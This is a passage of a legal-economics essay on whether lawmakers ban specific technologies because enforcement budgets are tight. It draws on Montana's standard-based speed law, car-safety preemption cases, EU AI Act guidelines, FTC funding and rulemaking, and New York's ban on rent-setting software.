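Scholars like to imagine a speed limit written as a standard, and Montana had one in the 1990s. Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and Montana went back to a daytime law without a number. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1995) required drivers to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", considering traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's slope, width and surface, and the view ahead. No other state lacked a numerical daytime limit for cars, according to Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, and Montana kept numerical limits at night.

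In March 1996, a Montana patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and ticketed him. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes a dry road, almost no traffic and a nearly new Camaro, but the road was narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional frost heaves. The patrolman thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

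The state's attorney general could not give a number either. When the judges asked him what speed a driver could safely assume was legal in a sound car on a clear, dry, nearly empty interstate, he replied that it depended. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, and each used their own judgment. One judge asked, "So I just don't know?" The attorney general agreed that a driver would not know, but said the statute gave "a lot of good guidance".

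In Kaplow's model, a person who pays enough for advice learns how the law applies. Here the state's chief law officer could not say how it applied. The court observed that finding a reasonable speed for that road meant calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they post signs. Neither drivers nor patrolmen could be expected to do this at the roadside.

The court in *State v. Stanko* voted four to three to strike down the speed provision as too vague to support a criminal charge. It left the laws against reckless and careless driving in place, so Montana could still punish people who endangered others. Justice Regnier dissented. He would have asked first whether the law reached constitutionally protected conduct, and then whether it was reasonably clear in the case at hand.

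The driving data do not show whether the standard made roads more dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* reported 215 road deaths in 1995, 198 in 1996, 261 in 1997 and at least 223 in 1998. The lowest and highest totals both came from full years without a daytime limit. The totals also include deaths at night, when numerical limits applied. Studies for the highway patrol found that average speeds were still rising in 1998, but its chief, Craig Reap, said some tourists had come to Montana just to drive fast. A Montana State University study found no major correlation between rising speeds and accidents per mile.

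Montana replaced its numerical speed limit with a standard that also let people drive faster. Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether a change in deaths came from the switch to a standard or from the higher speeds. A numerical limit of 85 mph might have had much the same effect.

Most drivers seem to have coped without numerical limits. Reap said that they instinctively drove reasonably, and that people who got tickets had typically been going much faster than the surrounding traffic. Yet polls showed that Montanans overwhelmingly wanted the limits back, and Reap said most people wanted a clearer idea of how fast they and those around them could drive.

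### Knowing that you comply

Montana's legislature restored numerical speed limits but kept the standard. The later version of the Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* sets a daytime limit of 70 miles per hour on ordinary highways outside towns. Below that limit, drivers must still go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. Drivers can therefore be sure that doing 85 on such a road is illegal, but not that doing 65 on ice is legal.

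Dickinson's objection to tool bans rests on the same distinction, since a firm that avoids a banned tool must still comply with the general laws against deception. He thinks that whether a rule is the only law on a question matters as much for firms' planning as whether it is clear.

He illustrates this with two Supreme Court cases about car safety. In both, a manufacturer had obeyed a clear federal rule and then faced a lawsuit under state law, where a jury could decide that the car was unreasonably dangerous. The manufacturers argued that the federal rule, as the higher law, preempted (displaced) the state law behind the lawsuit.

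In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier, who had been injured in a crash, argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag in her 1987 Accord. The Department of Transportation had at first required carmakers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their cars. The Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four. It found that the department had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual introduction, and that a state-law duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan.

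In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the rule let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain rear seats. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing the lap belt Mazda had fitted in a 1993 minivan. This time the Court allowed the lawsuit, because keeping that choice open was not an important aim of the rule. The department had left manufacturers the choice largely because of cost.

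Honda and Mazda could both tell exactly what the federal rule allowed, but not whether obeying it would protect them, since that depended on why the department had left them a choice. The Court answered that question 13 years after the car's model year in the first case and 18 years after it in the second. In the second case, the industry complained in a brief that a carmaker needs clarity "before it produces a car".

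The car cases support Dickinson's general point about overlapping laws better than they support his point about tool bans. Honda's airbag decision was lawful under the rule but possibly unlawful under the standard. A company that gives up A/B testing to comply with a ban does not face that conflict. It may still be sued over a misleading web page, so the ban does not remove that uncertainty, but the company would have faced the same risk without the ban.

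Lawmakers may also have good reasons to keep a standard alongside a rule. If obeying the rule were a complete defence, a firm that knew of a danger the rule didn't cover would have less reason to deal with it. Dickinson himself cites work by the economist Steven Shavell on when regulation and liability work better together than either does alone.

### Bans with vague wording

Some bans are unclear even about what they prohibit. Under California's privacy law, consent obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent. The state's regulations require companies to avoid "unnecessary burden or friction" and designs that substantially impair a user's autonomy or choice. Dickinson thinks such catch-all clauses amount to an instruction not to be "too tricky". He says nobody knows how similar wording in the DETOUR bill would apply to Duolingo's reminders or to autoplay on Netflix and YouTube.

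This criticism fits poorly with his premise that tool bans are rules. If a court has to judge how much friction is necessary, the law is a standard, and its vagueness is weak evidence about laws that name a tool precisely. California's regulations also contain definite rules. For example, opting out of the sale of personal data may not take more steps than opting back in, which a designer can check by counting clicks.

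The EU AI Act mixes definite and vague terms. Its ban on manipulative systems is a standard, but its ban on emotion recognition looks like a rule. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Firms still had questions about this ban, and the European Commission answered some of them in guidelines it published in February 2025, the month the prohibitions took effect.

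Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that concludes an employee is happy, but not software that detects that she is smiling. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its workers' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The ban also covers software that infers a worker's mood from the rhythm of her typing, but not software that infers it from the text of her emails, because text is not biometric data.

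A firm must also know whether its software is an "AI system". The Act's definition depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. The Commission issued separate guidelines on this, also in February 2025. They exclude basic data processing, as well as systems like a traditional chess program that searches moves using fixed heuristics. They also exclude some uses of established statistical methods such as linear regression, although the Commission accepts that these methods can infer. The Commission declined to give an exhaustive list or a mechanical test.

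The guidelines make the law more like a rule wherever they give a definite example, much as Kaplow expected a respected government study to do for "hazardous substances". But they do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company that breaks one of the prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Calfee and Craswell's model suggests that if authorities fined even slight violations heavily, firms operating near the legal limit would stay well within it and give up some lawful uses.

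Firms far from a ban's boundary face less uncertainty. An employer that wants to score its staff's happiness by webcam can be sure that the emotion ban applies, and a payroll department adding up hours can be sure that it doesn't. Johnston (1991) argues in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* that a bright-line rule with blurry edges does not create the same incentives as an open-ended balancing test. Korobkin describes how a rule loses this certainty when courts keep adding unpredictable exceptions, until it works like a standard.

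### Settling one question or all of them

A clear ban settles whether a company may use a tool, even if other legal questions remain. Suppose a company launching a shopping page would pay lawyers $10,000 to find out whether it may run A/B tests on the page and another $10,000 to find out whether the wording is misleading. A ban on A/B testing answers the first question and halves the company's legal bill, but the company loses the use of the tool.

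The value of that answer depends on how unclear the law was before. General law plainly allows a company to test two button colours, so a ban would remove almost no uncertainty. The law on cloned voices in automated calls was less clear until the FCC ruled on it in 2024. That ruling helped honest callers because they could learn, before investing in the technology, that they needed consent. Dickinson's argument is therefore strongest for tools whose ordinary uses are already clearly lawful.

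Lawmakers can settle more of the remaining questions by preempting other laws or creating a safe harbour. Preemption gives firms the most certainty when the statute specifies which laws it displaces. Honda and Mazda had to rely on implied preemption, and the federal safety statute provided that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress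 preempted them.

The House's moratorium would have blocked many of the laws that name AI, including some with definite requirements. It spared generally applicable laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as state laws against fraud and unfair practices. Firms would therefore have remained subject to the broad standards that Dickinson identifies as the main source of their uncertainty.

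## Do tight budgets push regulators towards rules?

If tool bans give firms little certainty, lawmakers must choose them for some other reason. Dickinson suggests pressure to act in a crisis and "budgetary constraints, which favor easy-to-police rules" over judging each case on its facts. He writes that the choice "appears" to come from these causes, and he does not try to measure either.

In a deception case, he reasons, the FTC has to show separately for each seller that the seller's practice confused at least a substantial minority of reasonable customers into a purchase they did not want. Finding out whether a seller ran A/B tests should take less work. Naming a technique is also easier than defining deception in advance.

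### What the FTC can afford

Dickinson counts 181,297 reports of online fraud in 2019 and 358,882 in 2023. In 2022, the FTC started fewer than 200 consumer-protection actions, the vast majority of them unrelated to online scams. Lina Khan, then its chair, told Congress that year that the agency had about two-thirds as many staff as at the start of 1980. In August 2022, when the FTC asked for comments on possible rules about online tracking, it wrote that its "limited resources today can make it challenging to investigate and act" case by case.

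Fraud rose less steadily than the first and last figures suggest. Those figures cover online shopping, and Dickinson's count was already 397,735 for 2020, when the pandemic led people to shop from home. In October 2020 the FTC also began to include internet auctions, so the earlier and later figures measure slightly different things. Pew Research Center's *Reports of online shopping fraud have fallen since 2020* lists 462,949 reports for 2021 and 387,398 for 2024, a fall of 16 per cent.

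People filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million in 2024, and reported losing $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's report to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC brought 40 actions involving fraud in fiscal year 2025. These totals cover much more than online shopping, so they do not extend Dickinson's series.

The FTC's funding has meanwhile fallen from $425.7 million in fiscal year 2025 to $383.6 million in 2026, a cut of 10 per cent before inflation, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. About half of the budget goes to consumer protection. At the 2025 level, that half came to roughly $71 for each fraud report, and it also had to pay for other work, such as protecting children's privacy.

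One action can cover thousands of victims, so comparing 40 actions with 3 million reports overstates how much fraud goes unchallenged. One of the FTC's 2025 lawsuits concerned an investment-training business that had allegedly taken in more than a billion dollars. Even so, the agency cannot pursue most of the frauds it hears about.

That shortage doesn't explain why anyone would ban a tool, because the FTC has other ways to save money. In 2025 it reached a $5 million settlement with Paddle, a payment processor, over allegations that Paddle had collected payments for technical-support scammers in Cyprus. Cutting off a processor can be cheaper than pursuing its customers abroad, where the FTC may have to hire local lawyers and ask foreign courts for evidence.

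A tool ban would do little to reduce the cost of those foreign investigations. Swindlers in other countries are hard to find and hard to recover money from, whether the charge is deception or illegal A/B testing. If proving deception accounts for a fifth of the cost of an average fraud case, and a ban removed that cost, the money for 40 actions would pay for 50. The saving could be larger in a case against a well-known company, which is easy to find and can afford to argue for years about whether its website misled anyone.

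### Laws whose breaches are easy to spot

Economists have given a more general reason why costly enforcement might favour bans. They usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, because people for whom the activity is worth more than the harm it does can pay the tax and carry on. But *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) points out that a tax can be much harder to enforce than a ban.

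Their example is the sale of liquor on Sundays. If the state taxes Sunday sales more heavily, a shopkeeper can record them as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to catch him. If the state bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open. Neighbours can do the same and complain to the police.

In their model, an enforcer brings a case only if a conviction is worth more to him than it costs. In simplified notation, let *v* be the value of a conviction to him, *d* the cost of discovering that someone has not paid the tax, and *t* the cost of proving a case in court. Breaches of the ban cost nothing to discover, so he will enforce the ban if *v > t*, but the tax only if *v > d + t*.

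Suppose that polluting is worth $130 to half the firms in an industry and $40 to the other half, and that each firm does $100 of harm. If nobody enforces any law, every firm pollutes, and society loses an average of $15 per firm. A tax of $100 drives out the firms that gain only $40. The others stay, and society gains an average of $15 per firm. Some of those that stay will cheat on the tax, but the risk of a fine is still enough to keep the low-value firms out. A ban closes the whole industry, so society neither gains nor loses. If discovering tax evasion costs $40 and proving a case costs $20, the best available law depends on the enforcer:

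| What a conviction is worth to the enforcer | Laws he will enforce | Best available result, per firm |
|---|---|---|
| More than $60 | Tax or ban | $15 gain, from the tax |
| $20 to $60 | Ban only | No gain or loss, from the ban |
| Less than $20 | Neither | $15 loss |

The enforcer in Glaeser and Shleifer's model responds to incentives and has no fixed budget, but similar reasoning applies to an agency that can spend only a limited amount on each case. A moderate shortage of money favours a ban, because an agency whose limit falls from $70 to $40 can no longer enforce the tax, and a ban becomes the best law available. A severe shortage makes the ban useless, because an agency with a limit of $10 can't enforce it either.

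Even if Dickinson is right that budgets push lawmakers towards bans, those bans may still be the right choice. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a government that wants the best for society sometimes chooses a ban because enforcing it costs less. Dickinson contrasts budgets with "careful deliberation", as though lawmakers who cared about costs had failed to think about the merits. To show that a budget-driven ban is a mistake, he would need to show that it harms honest users more than the savings on enforcement are worth.

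This reasoning fits a tool ban better when people outside the company can see the tool being used. Anyone who answers the telephone can hear a recorded voice, but outsiders can't see a company divide its users into groups for an A/B test. To find breaches of the DETOUR bill, the FTC would therefore have needed company records or an informant. A customer who has paid for an unwanted subscription will often notice the charge, so for some online practices the harm may be easier to detect than the tool.

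The model also compares two laws that are both rules, since the state sets the tax before anyone opens a shop. It shows that breaches of some rules are cheaper to detect than breaches of others. But Glaeser and Shleifer extended their argument to "bright line" rules in general, which make violations easier to verify and let an official's superiors check whether he is doing his job. They thought such rules especially useful where private citizens do much of the enforcing. Dickinson wants private lawsuits to play a larger part in combating online fraud, which on this reasoning is an argument for giving the plaintiffs clearer rules.

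Hay, Shleifer and Vishny, whose work Glaeser and Shleifer mention, recommended bright-line rules for Russia's legal reforms in 1996 because courts and officials could verify violations more easily. This was advice for a country with a weak administration, and it does not show that governments with less money actually write more definite laws. People also find ways around bright-line rules. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

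### Strict limits in place of inspections

An agency short of money can also make a law stricter. Neilson and Kim's *A Standard-Setting Agency and Environmental Enforcement* models a regulator that sets a limit on emissions and decides how to enforce it. Its first priority is to spend its whole budget, but it also cares about the industry and environmental groups. If the budget is small enough, the regulator sets the strictest possible limit and enforces it in whatever way minimises violations. If the budget is large, it achieves the level of pollution it wants, which is lower than is best for society because the regulator ignores what its policy costs consumers.

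The structure of the model suggests why strictness can replace spending. A firm that exceeds the limit risks a fine, and the fine grows faster than the excess does. Lowering the limit turns the same emissions into a larger violation, so the firm cuts back even if inspections are as rare as before. If *e* is the firm's emissions, *s* the limit, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the fine, the firm keeps polluting until the profit from one more unit equals

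*p × F′(e − s)*,

where *F′* is how fast the fine rises with the excess.

Suppose a firm emitting *e* units of pollution makes a profit of $100 − $10*e* from one more unit, and the fine for exceeding the limit is $20 multiplied by the square of the excess. If the agency detects a quarter of violations, the firm emits eight units under a limit of six and five units under a limit of zero. An agency that detected half of violations could get emissions down to five with a limit of 2.5. The poorer agency can therefore make up for its lower detection rate by setting a stricter limit, although a limit of zero means that every firm that pollutes is breaking the law.

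A limit of zero is a ban, so the model gives a reason why an agency with a small budget might ban a tool when a better-funded one would only restrict its use. This explanation fails if the fine is the same for every violation, because a firm that breaks the law then gains nothing by exceeding the limit by less. The model also can't explain a preference for rules over standards, because Neilson and Kim's "standard" is a numerical limit, which makes it a rule, and their regulator chooses only how strict to make it.

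### Agencies with many cases

Some evidence links heavy workloads to definite rules. Diver compared how four federal agencies set fines and found that the one with the most cases, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the clearest criteria for setting them. His most detailed example is disability insurance.

Under American law, workers qualify for disability benefits if a medical condition leaves them unable to do "any substantial gainful activity". Until 1978, officials weighed each claimant's age, education and work experience individually, and relied heavily on experts who knew the job market. The Social Security Administration then replaced much of that judgment with a grid. An official determines how much physical effort the claimant can manage, then uses the grid to look up whether someone with that capacity, age group, education and work skills counts as disabled.

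The agency received 1.23 million applications in 1981. Requests for hearings rose from 121,504 in 1974 to 281,700 in 1981. One study estimated that a hearing cost $500 to $1,000, so hearing every 1981 request would have cost $141 million to $282 million. The agency also had trouble supervising the decision-makers, who included staff in 50 state governments and about 700 independent-minded judges. With a grid, it could check whether two officials had given the same answer to the same facts.

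The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). An appeals court had required officials to identify specific jobs that a claimant could do. The Supreme Court held that the agency could settle by regulation what kinds of jobs exist in the national economy, without arguing the point again at each hearing.

Diver thought the grid saved more than it cost, despite its complexity. He noted that the average wait for a successful initial claim fell from 110 days in 1976 to 85 in 1978. The agency adopted the grid in 1978, so the grid can explain little of that fall. But Diver treated the grid as part of a longer move towards objective criteria, which had begun with the medical side of the decision.

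The grid is evidence about the effect of caseloads more than of budgets. An agency with 1.23 million applications has good reason to settle common questions in advance even if Congress funds it well. The grid was also expensive to develop, and a poorer agency might have put it off. Unlike a ban on a tool, the grid is used to decide who receives a benefit and does not restrict anyone's conduct. It is also far more detailed than such a ban, so an agency that wants to decide cases cheaply does not necessarily have to accept a crude law.

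Diver's other case studies fit the caseload explanation less well:

| Agency | Decisions it faced | Law it used | Does caseload explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | 1.23 million applications in 1981 | Detailed grid | Yes |
| Comptroller of the Currency (bank charters) | About 120 applications a year in the 1970s | Vague list of factors | Yes |
| Federal Aviation Administration (pilots' retirement) | 80 pilots due to reach 60 by 1962 | Fixed age limit | No |
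| Immigration and Naturalization Service (permanent residence for visitors) | A "staggering" number | Official's discretion | No |

The aviation agency adopted its age limit when few pilots were near 60. Diver attributes the choice largely to the lack of a better test of fitness to fly. By the 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 pilots reached 60 each year, so caseload was a stronger reason to keep the rule than it had been to adopt it.

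The immigration agency kept its standard despite a heavy caseload. An earlier study by Abraham Sofaer had found that the agency eventually reversed more than 90 per cent of the refusals that applicants appealed, which suggests that its officials wasted much effort. In 1979 the agency proposed a modest list of factors for and against each applicant, but withdrew it two years later. Some of its district officials feared that lawyers would use the new wording to bring more appeals. Diver found this hard to take seriously and thought clearer rules would have saved money. An overworked agency may therefore avoid rules because it expects, perhaps wrongly, that they will create more work.

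Diver chose these four agencies to illustrate his theory, so they cannot show how often caseload and precision go together.

### What a rule costs the agency

The immigration officials worried about litigation over how to apply a rule. An agency also has to pay to write the rule and defend it in court, as the FTC found when it tried to make subscriptions easier to cancel.

The FTC began that project in 2019 to update a 1973 rule on negative-option (opt-out) marketing. It issued the final "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, days before it was due to take effect nationwide.

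The court objected to how the FTC had made the rule. If a rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the FTC must first publish a preliminary analysis that considers alternatives. The National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC’s “Click-to-Cancel” Negative Option Rule* (2025) reports that the agency had wrongly put the effect below that figure and skipped the analysis. The FTC argued that any error was harmless, but according to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the court called the procedural deficiencies "fatal".

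The agency had spent five years on a rule that never applied to anyone. Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) explains that it could still sue under older laws, such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. That phrase is a standard, and the FTC was already using it against Amazon over Prime subscriptions. The lawsuit bound only Amazon, whereas the rule would have covered all companies. But in September 2025, a little over two years after the FTC sued, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

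Cities and states can also write such rules. Bode (2026) reports in *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On* that New York City announced its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it issued the federal rule, had advised the city's new mayor. Her involvement in both suggests that officials' policy convictions can matter as well as their budgets.

### An agency that stayed poor and kept suing

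The FTC seems to have written more rules when it had more money, the opposite of what one would expect if tight budgets pushed it towards rules. In 1975, when the agency was close to its largest size, Congress confirmed and expanded its power to write consumer-protection rules, and the FTC began a wave of them. In 1980, after businesses objected, Congress restricted that power, in part by requiring the preliminary analysis that the FTC later skipped when it made the click-to-cancel rule. The FTC then lost staff and relied mainly on lawsuits, which Dickinson himself describes as its traditional preference. Because Congress made rules harder to write shortly before the staff shrank, this history cannot isolate the effect of money.

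The most recent budget cut did not lead the FTC towards rules either. Its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, describes the FTC as "a cop on the beat" that investigates wrongdoing and brings lawsuits. The FTC has also dropped a policy that required health apps to warn users when someone breached their medical data, as part of what Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* calls "regulatory streamlining". Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency needed a larger budget because lawsuits are expensive and it had to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals.

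This episode is weak evidence against Dickinson too, because the FTC's leadership changed in 2025. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* proposed the $42.1 million cut that Congress later made. Leaders who wanted a smaller agency may also have wanted fewer rules, whatever they thought about the cost of enforcing them.

The Supreme Court had meanwhile given the FTC a reason to write rules, one largely unrelated to its budget. For about forty years, the agency had used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to obtain most of the money it recovered for victims of fraud. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Court held unanimously that this section does not authorise such payments. The FTC can still go straight to court for refunds if a company has broken one of its rules. If the company has only violated the general ban on deception, the agency must first win an administrative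 case, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

After the 2021 decision, the FTC could win refunds more easily by enforcing a rule than by enforcing the general ban. In 2024 it issued a rule against impersonating businesses or government agencies, and cited the decision as one reason. The rule bans this conduct whether the impersonator uses a letter, a telephone or a cloned voice, which shows that an agency that needs a rule can write one without banning a particular technology.

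The decision also complicates Dickinson's best evidence, the FTC's statement about limited resources. The FTC made that statement in August 2022, 16 months after *AMG*. By then it had two reasons to prefer rules, and the statement does not show which mattered more.

### Who pays for what

Several of Dickinson's examples come from legislators or voters, who do not have to run the FTC on its budget. Senators introduced the DETOUR bill, and California voters approved the state's provision on dark patterns in a 2020 ballot. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a 2023 bill that would have removed an immunity protecting online services from many lawsuits whenever the claim involved their use of generative AI. That bill names a technology, but it would have made enforcement easier by letting more people sue under general law, not by giving the FTC a simple rule to police.

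Kaplow noted that legislators bear the cost of writing a law but not most of the cost of enforcing it, which may draw them to standards even when a rule would cost less overall. Diver also expected legislatures to favour open-ended wording, because precise words are harder to agree on when more people are involved and their values differ more. Neither argument explains why a legislature would ban a tool to save an agency money. Members of Congress who worry that the FTC can't afford enough lawsuits could instead vote it a larger budget.

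An agency that writes its own rules is in a different position, because it pays both for the rule and for the cases. Suppose that writing and defending a rule costs $4 million, that each case costs $1 million under a standard, and that each costs $500,000 under the rule. The number of cases the agency can bring over several years then depends on its total budget and on who pays for the rule:

| Agency's total budget | Cases under a standard | Cases if the agency pays for the rule | Cases if the legislature pays for the rule |
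|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| $8 million | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| $20 million | 20 | 32 | 40 |

With $20 million, the agency gains from writing the rule. With $5 million, it would spend most of its money writing the rule and have little left to enforce it. A tight budget therefore pushes this agency away from rules, the opposite of what Dickinson expects. His claim is more plausible when someone else writes the rule, because the poor agency can then bring twice as many cases for the same money. It may also hold if the rule persuades most firms to comply without a lawsuit, since the agency then needs fewer cases.

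The agency's accounts also leave out costs that fall on other people. If a ban on A/B testing saved the FTC $1 million in legal work but cost honest companies and their customers $5 million, an agency that looked only at its own budget would count only the saving, while Glaeser and Shleifer's benevolent government would also count the $5 million. Dickinson has most reason to worry about budget-driven bans when an agency ignores such costs.

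An agency might also turn down a lawsuit that would recover many times its cost for the public, if the agency could not keep the money. The FTC returned $354 million to consumers and the Treasury in fiscal year 2025, close to its entire budget for the following year, but it could not spend that money on more investigations.

### How to test the claim

Ruhl, Nash and Salzman (2017), in *The Production Function of the Regulatory State*, found almost no research on how the funding of regulatory agencies affects the results they are meant to achieve. In their case study of the Environmental Protection Agency, a former deputy head of the agency told them that its staff had fallen from 16,300 in 1990 to 15,300 in 2016. Its budget had also fallen after adjusting for inflation. Yet American air had become much cleaner over roughly the same period.

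Ruhl and his co-authors found no statistically significant relationship between air pollution and the funding of the EPA and state agencies, but warned that poor data limited their analysis. One possible explanation is that old rules keep working after an agency has paid for them. A car built to meet an emissions limit stays cleaner even if the EPA can't afford inspectors next year. If so, an agency that expects its budget to shrink may do well to write a rule while it still has the money.

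Their study measures pollution, but Dickinson's claim is about the wording of laws. Neither he nor the economists whose models support him compare how precise an agency's laws were before and after its budget changed. That comparison requires a way to measure precision across large numbers of laws.

Walters (2019), in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, shows that researchers can measure how vague regulations are. He applied linguistic analysis to the text of federal rules issued from 1982 to 2016 and found that they did not become measurably vaguer in response to a 1997 Supreme Court decision. By one measure, they arguably became more specific over time. Critics had argued that the decision encouraged agencies to write vague rules, because it told judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations.

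Counting vague words would not be enough to test Dickinson's claim. The 1991 definition of an autodialler contains few obviously vague words, yet courts disagreed for years about what it covered. Researchers could also use Diver's survey, which measures how far people agree when they apply a law to invented cases. They would also have to read each provision and record whether it depends on a named technology, since a budget cut might lead an agency to write more rules about conduct but none about particular technologies.

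It is harder to find budget changes that are unrelated to what an agency wants to regulate. The FTC's 2026 cut does not qualify, because the agency's leaders proposed it. Merger fees look more promising, since they supply most of the FTC's funding and vary with the number of large mergers. But for 2027 the agency expected to lose about $24 million in merger fees and asked for about $25 million more from general taxation. If Congress usually makes up such losses, a slump in mergers will not change how much the agency can spend.

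The automatic federal spending cuts of 2013 would be a better place to start. They applied across many agencies at once, so Congress was not singling out agencies whose rules it disliked. Researchers could compare agencies that lost a large share of their funding with similar agencies that lost little, and see whether the wording of their new laws diverged afterwards. They would have to follow each agency for at least five years, given how long the click-to-cancel rule took. They would also have to allow for differences in caseload, or they might mistake the effect of more cases for that of a smaller budget.

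American states would provide more cases. When a recession reduces tax revenue, states that must balance their budgets may have to cut spending on the attorneys general who enforce consumer law. If Dickinson is right, the states with the deepest cuts should then pass more bans on named tools than other states, even after accounting for differences in party control.

Researchers should also measure money for enforcement separately from money for writing rules. If an agency lost only trial lawyers and investigators, Dickinson's claim implies that its new laws would become more definite. If it lost only the economists and lawyers who prepare rules, it would probably issue fewer rules and rely more on its existing standards. A study of total budgets alone might find no effect because these two responses cancelled out.

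## What else leads lawmakers to ban tools?

Legislators ban tools even when they won't have to pay to enforce the ban, so tight budgets can't be the whole explanation. Dickinson also suggested pressure to act in a crisis, and there are at least five other possibilities. Three recent groups of laws can be used to check them: bans on rent-setting software, Illinois's limits on AI in therapy, and bans on software that makes fake nude images.

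### Rival explanations

Dickinson traces a cycle from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. After a scandal, politicians want voters to see them respond. Voters can recognise a law that names the tool in the headlines as a response more easily than extra money for enforcing an old law.

Fear of blame can also lead lawmakers to ban a tool, even when there is no panic. Someone harmed by a chatbot can testify before a committee, but someone a banned chatbot would have helped never learns what she missed. A legislator therefore risks more blame for allowing a tool than for banning it, even if the ban does more harm overall.

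Lobbying tends to favor small groups whose members each have a lot at stake. Suppose a ban earns each of 1,000 firms an extra $10,000 and costs each of 2 million customers $10. The customers lose $20 million in total and the firms gain only $10 million, but a $10 loss gives each customer little reason to lobby. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to win such contests. A profession that fears losing work to a machine could win them in the same way.

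Some legislators may doubt that officials and judges will apply a flexible law well, and a tool ban leaves officials and judges less to decide. City bans on face recognition are the clearest case, because the cities distrusted the officials who were using the tool.

Lawmakers may also think that using the tool is wrong whatever the consequences. Or they may object only to its misuse but believe that nobody can observe the misuse, so they ban something easier to see. This differs from a worry about budgets, because even an agency with unlimited money can't prosecute acts that nobody knows about.

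| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to be seen to act | The law soon follows a scandal but would not have prevented it | Lawmakers spent years on the bill or narrowed it to fit the problem |
| Blame for visible harm | Lawmakers discuss victims and ignore known benefits | They exempt valuable uses |
| Lobbying | A group that gains from the ban wrote or promoted it | The industry's leading firm opposes the ban, and no other organised group gains |
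| Distrust of officials | The law fixes penalties and leaves little to judgment | The law gives officials wide discretion |
| The tool is the harm | The law forbids the tool even where no further harm could follow | The law spares uses that do no further harm |
| Misuse is hard to observe | Laws against the misuse have failed, and the tool is easier to see | The tool is as well hidden as the misuse |

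### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a property software company, collects public and private data from competing landlords, such as vacancies and lease renewals, and recommends a rent to each. Critics say that landlords who follow the same company's recommendations stop undercutting one another.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that rent-setting software cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023, according to Briefly's *Hochul signs bill banning NY landlords from using algorithm software*. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the cost lower, at about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million homes, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. They also found that landlords with the software cut rents more than others did when the market was weak, so the software does more than help landlords coordinate.

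General antitrust law already forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it is harder to apply when each landlord has signed a contract only with the same pricing-software company. In August 2025, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not broken antitrust law merely by licensing the same pricing software.

New York's legislature made the agreement easier to prove. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which has three parts:

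- collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords who do not share an owner;
- processing that information by computation;
- recommending rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

A landlord who knowingly or recklessly bases rents on such recommendations has made an unlawful agreement under the Act, even if he has never spoken to another landlord. A court therefore has to examine what the software does and what the landlord knew, but it does not have to find a conspiracy.

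This supports the explanation that misuse is hard to observe. The bill's sponsor, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, said the law would "make clear that rent price-fixing via artificial intelligence is against the law", according to GlobeSt's *New York State Signs Law Banning Landlords From Using AI* (2025).

Some New York legislators objected to the tool itself. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the real property law*, a bill that did not pass, declared that pricing decisions "should always be made by the landlord". On that view, a landlord should not let software decide, even if it uses only his own records. The enacted law does not cover software that uses only one landlord's data, because such software performs no coordinating function. The law also exempts products that calculate limits under rent-control and affordable-housing programmes.

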